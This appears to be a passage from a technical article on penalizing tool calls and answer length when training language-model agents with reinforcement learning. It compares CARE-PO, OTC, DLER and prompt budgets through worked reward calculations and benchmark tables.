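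Ye and colleagues set a reference number of calls for each task before training. Their program takes a successful attempt, and a language model reduces it to the essential steps. The method, CARE-PO, then multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))

where u is the number of calls divided by the reference number, plus the share of the necessary evidence that the agent failed to collect. A larger γ makes calls more expensive. At γ = 1, an attempt that collects all the evidence earns 1.23 with half the reference number of calls, 1 with the full number and 0.62 with twice as many. A repeated call counts double.

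The penalty for missing evidence keeps the model from gaining by guessing without doing research. But it also applies when the model already knows the answer. A correct answer earns 1 without any calls and 1.23 if the model makes half the reference number of calls to confirm it, so the reward encourages calls the model doesn't need.

Developers can penalize long written reasoning in the same way. NVIDIA's DLER, from 2025, cuts off answers at a fixed length, so an unfinished answer earns no reward. A strict cutoff produces more groups in which no attempt succeeds. If the model succeeds in half its attempts but half of its correct answers are too long, the chance that a group of eight contains no success rises from 0.4% to 10%. DLER argues that earlier length penalties reduced accuracy mainly because of how the models were trained, and it changes the normalization, the clipping and the choice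 of groups.

### Why a price can teach the wrong lesson

A penalty can stop a model from learning to use a tool that would later help it. Suppose a model is still bad at using a tool, and succeeds 32% of the time with one call and 30% without. A penalty of 0.05 outweighs this small gain, so training reduces tool use. With practice, the model might have reached 70% with the call, a gain much larger than the penalty. This is another form of the hot stove effect. A smaller penalty on hard tasks reduces the problem. So does adding the penalty only after the model has learned to use the tool, as Zeng and colleagues did with a penalty of 0.05 per call.

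A lucky guess can also change how much the reward penalizes tool calls. In OTC, one correct guess without tools sets n to zero for that question. Suppose two calls lead to success 70% of the time and four calls 90% of the time. With n = 2 and a maximum of four calls, the expected rewards are 0.70 for two calls and 0.78 for four. After one lucky guess, they fall to 0.49 and 0.45, so training now favors two calls, although the question is no easier. If a guess is right 5% of the time, the chance of at least one lucky guess in 16 attempts is 56%.

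A fixed reference number avoids this problem, but it can be wrong from the start. Such an error can reverse a choice even if, as Ye and colleagues argue, it changes only the strength of the pressure to make fewer calls. Suppose six calls lead to success 90% of the time and two calls 50% of the time. Leaving aside missing evidence and partial credit for failures, CARE-PO with γ = 1 favors six calls if the reference number is 6, but two calls if it is 2, by 0.50 to 0.47.

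GRPO's normalization can make the size of the developer's penalty irrelevant. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy problem succeed, half of them with one call and half with two. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.90. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for successes and failures in an evenly split group. A penalty of 0.001 would produce the same advantages. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only when the group contains both successes and failures.

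If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, the same thing happens when every attempt fails. The attempts then differ only in their number of calls, so training pushes the model toward fewer calls on a problem it hasn't yet learned to solve. Multiplying the reward avoids this case, because all failures earn zero, but it doesn't help when every attempt succeeds. Not dividing by the standard deviation would keep the penalty at its intended size in both cases.

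In the worst case, the model stops using tools. When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with OTC, its tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after 300 steps, so they had to test an earlier version. Once no rollout in a group calls a tool, the group contains no evidence that a call would help, and the model is unlikely to start using tools again. CARE-PO therefore adds a successful attempt with tool calls to every group. Models trained with CARE-PO kept using tools at all three sizes tested.

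A penalty on calls also covers only what the developer counts. OTC counts every call equally, whether it costs a cent or a dollar. As Ye and colleagues point out, each tool response stays in the context, and the model processes it again at every later turn. If each response adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens of responses in a task with ten calls, compared with 15,000 in a task with five. An early call therefore adds more processing than a late one, and a flat penalty per call doesn't reflect this. Reducing calls may also lower some uncounted costs. In *ToolSciVer*, the efficiency term halved the length of responses.

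### Informing the agent or training it

Ye and colleagues compared both approaches using Qwen3.5-9B on 165 GAIA questions, with three runs for each method. CARE-PO trains one model with two penalties per call. A label in the prompt selects low or high effort, and the penalty is 2.25 times as high for low effort as for high effort.

| Method | Success rate | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.2% | 8.26 |
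| Budget stated in the prompt | 35.4% | 8.50 |
| OTC | 40.6% | 5.01 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |

Stating a budget in the prompt lowered the success rate and saved no calls, whereas training saved many. Budget Tracker, which updates the remaining budget after every call, had better results, but it was tested with larger models. The two studies also used different questions, so they don't show which of these differences matters.

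More than half of CARE-PO's savings at low effort came from attempts in which the original model had reached the limit of 20 calls. These made up 15.6% of the original model's attempts, and almost all of them ended in a wrong answer. A program that detects repeated calls might achieve part of the same saving without training. Of the calls that CARE-PO removed, a language model classified about a fifth as necessary. On four other sets of questions, most of which need only a few searches, the 9B model's success rate fell at both effort levels. On 2Wiki, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort.

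A wrong price does little harm if two actions are nearly equal in utility. In the example from the beginning, an agent that assumes a price of 0.04 per minute chooses the slow method over the fast one. This loses the equivalent of 0.06 of a success per attempt if the true price is 0.06, and 0.60 if it is 0.15. When a price changes, a developer can correct the number in a prompt at once, but a model trained with one fixed price has to be retrained. Liu and colleagues, who developed INTENT, reject training for this reason, and also because new tools appear and the quality of existing ones changes.

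Training a model with varied costs doesn't necessarily make it respond to them. Ding and colleagues tested this with a coding task in which the model had to read a data file of unknown format. It could test its assumptions about the format first or run its code immediately, and the prompt stated the cost of each choice. After training with GRPO on a range of costs, the model still tested first every time, even when the cost of running the code was low. When the prompt also gave the probability of each format, the trained model adjusted its behavior to the costs.

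| Model | Average reward without format probabilities | Average reward with format probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| After training | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Training raised the reward by about 0.03, the probabilities raised it by about 0.01, and the model did best with both. The probabilities came from a small predictor trained on file names, and this predictor was about as accurate as the task allowed. With less accurate predictors, the benefit shrank gradually, so rough estimates were still useful.
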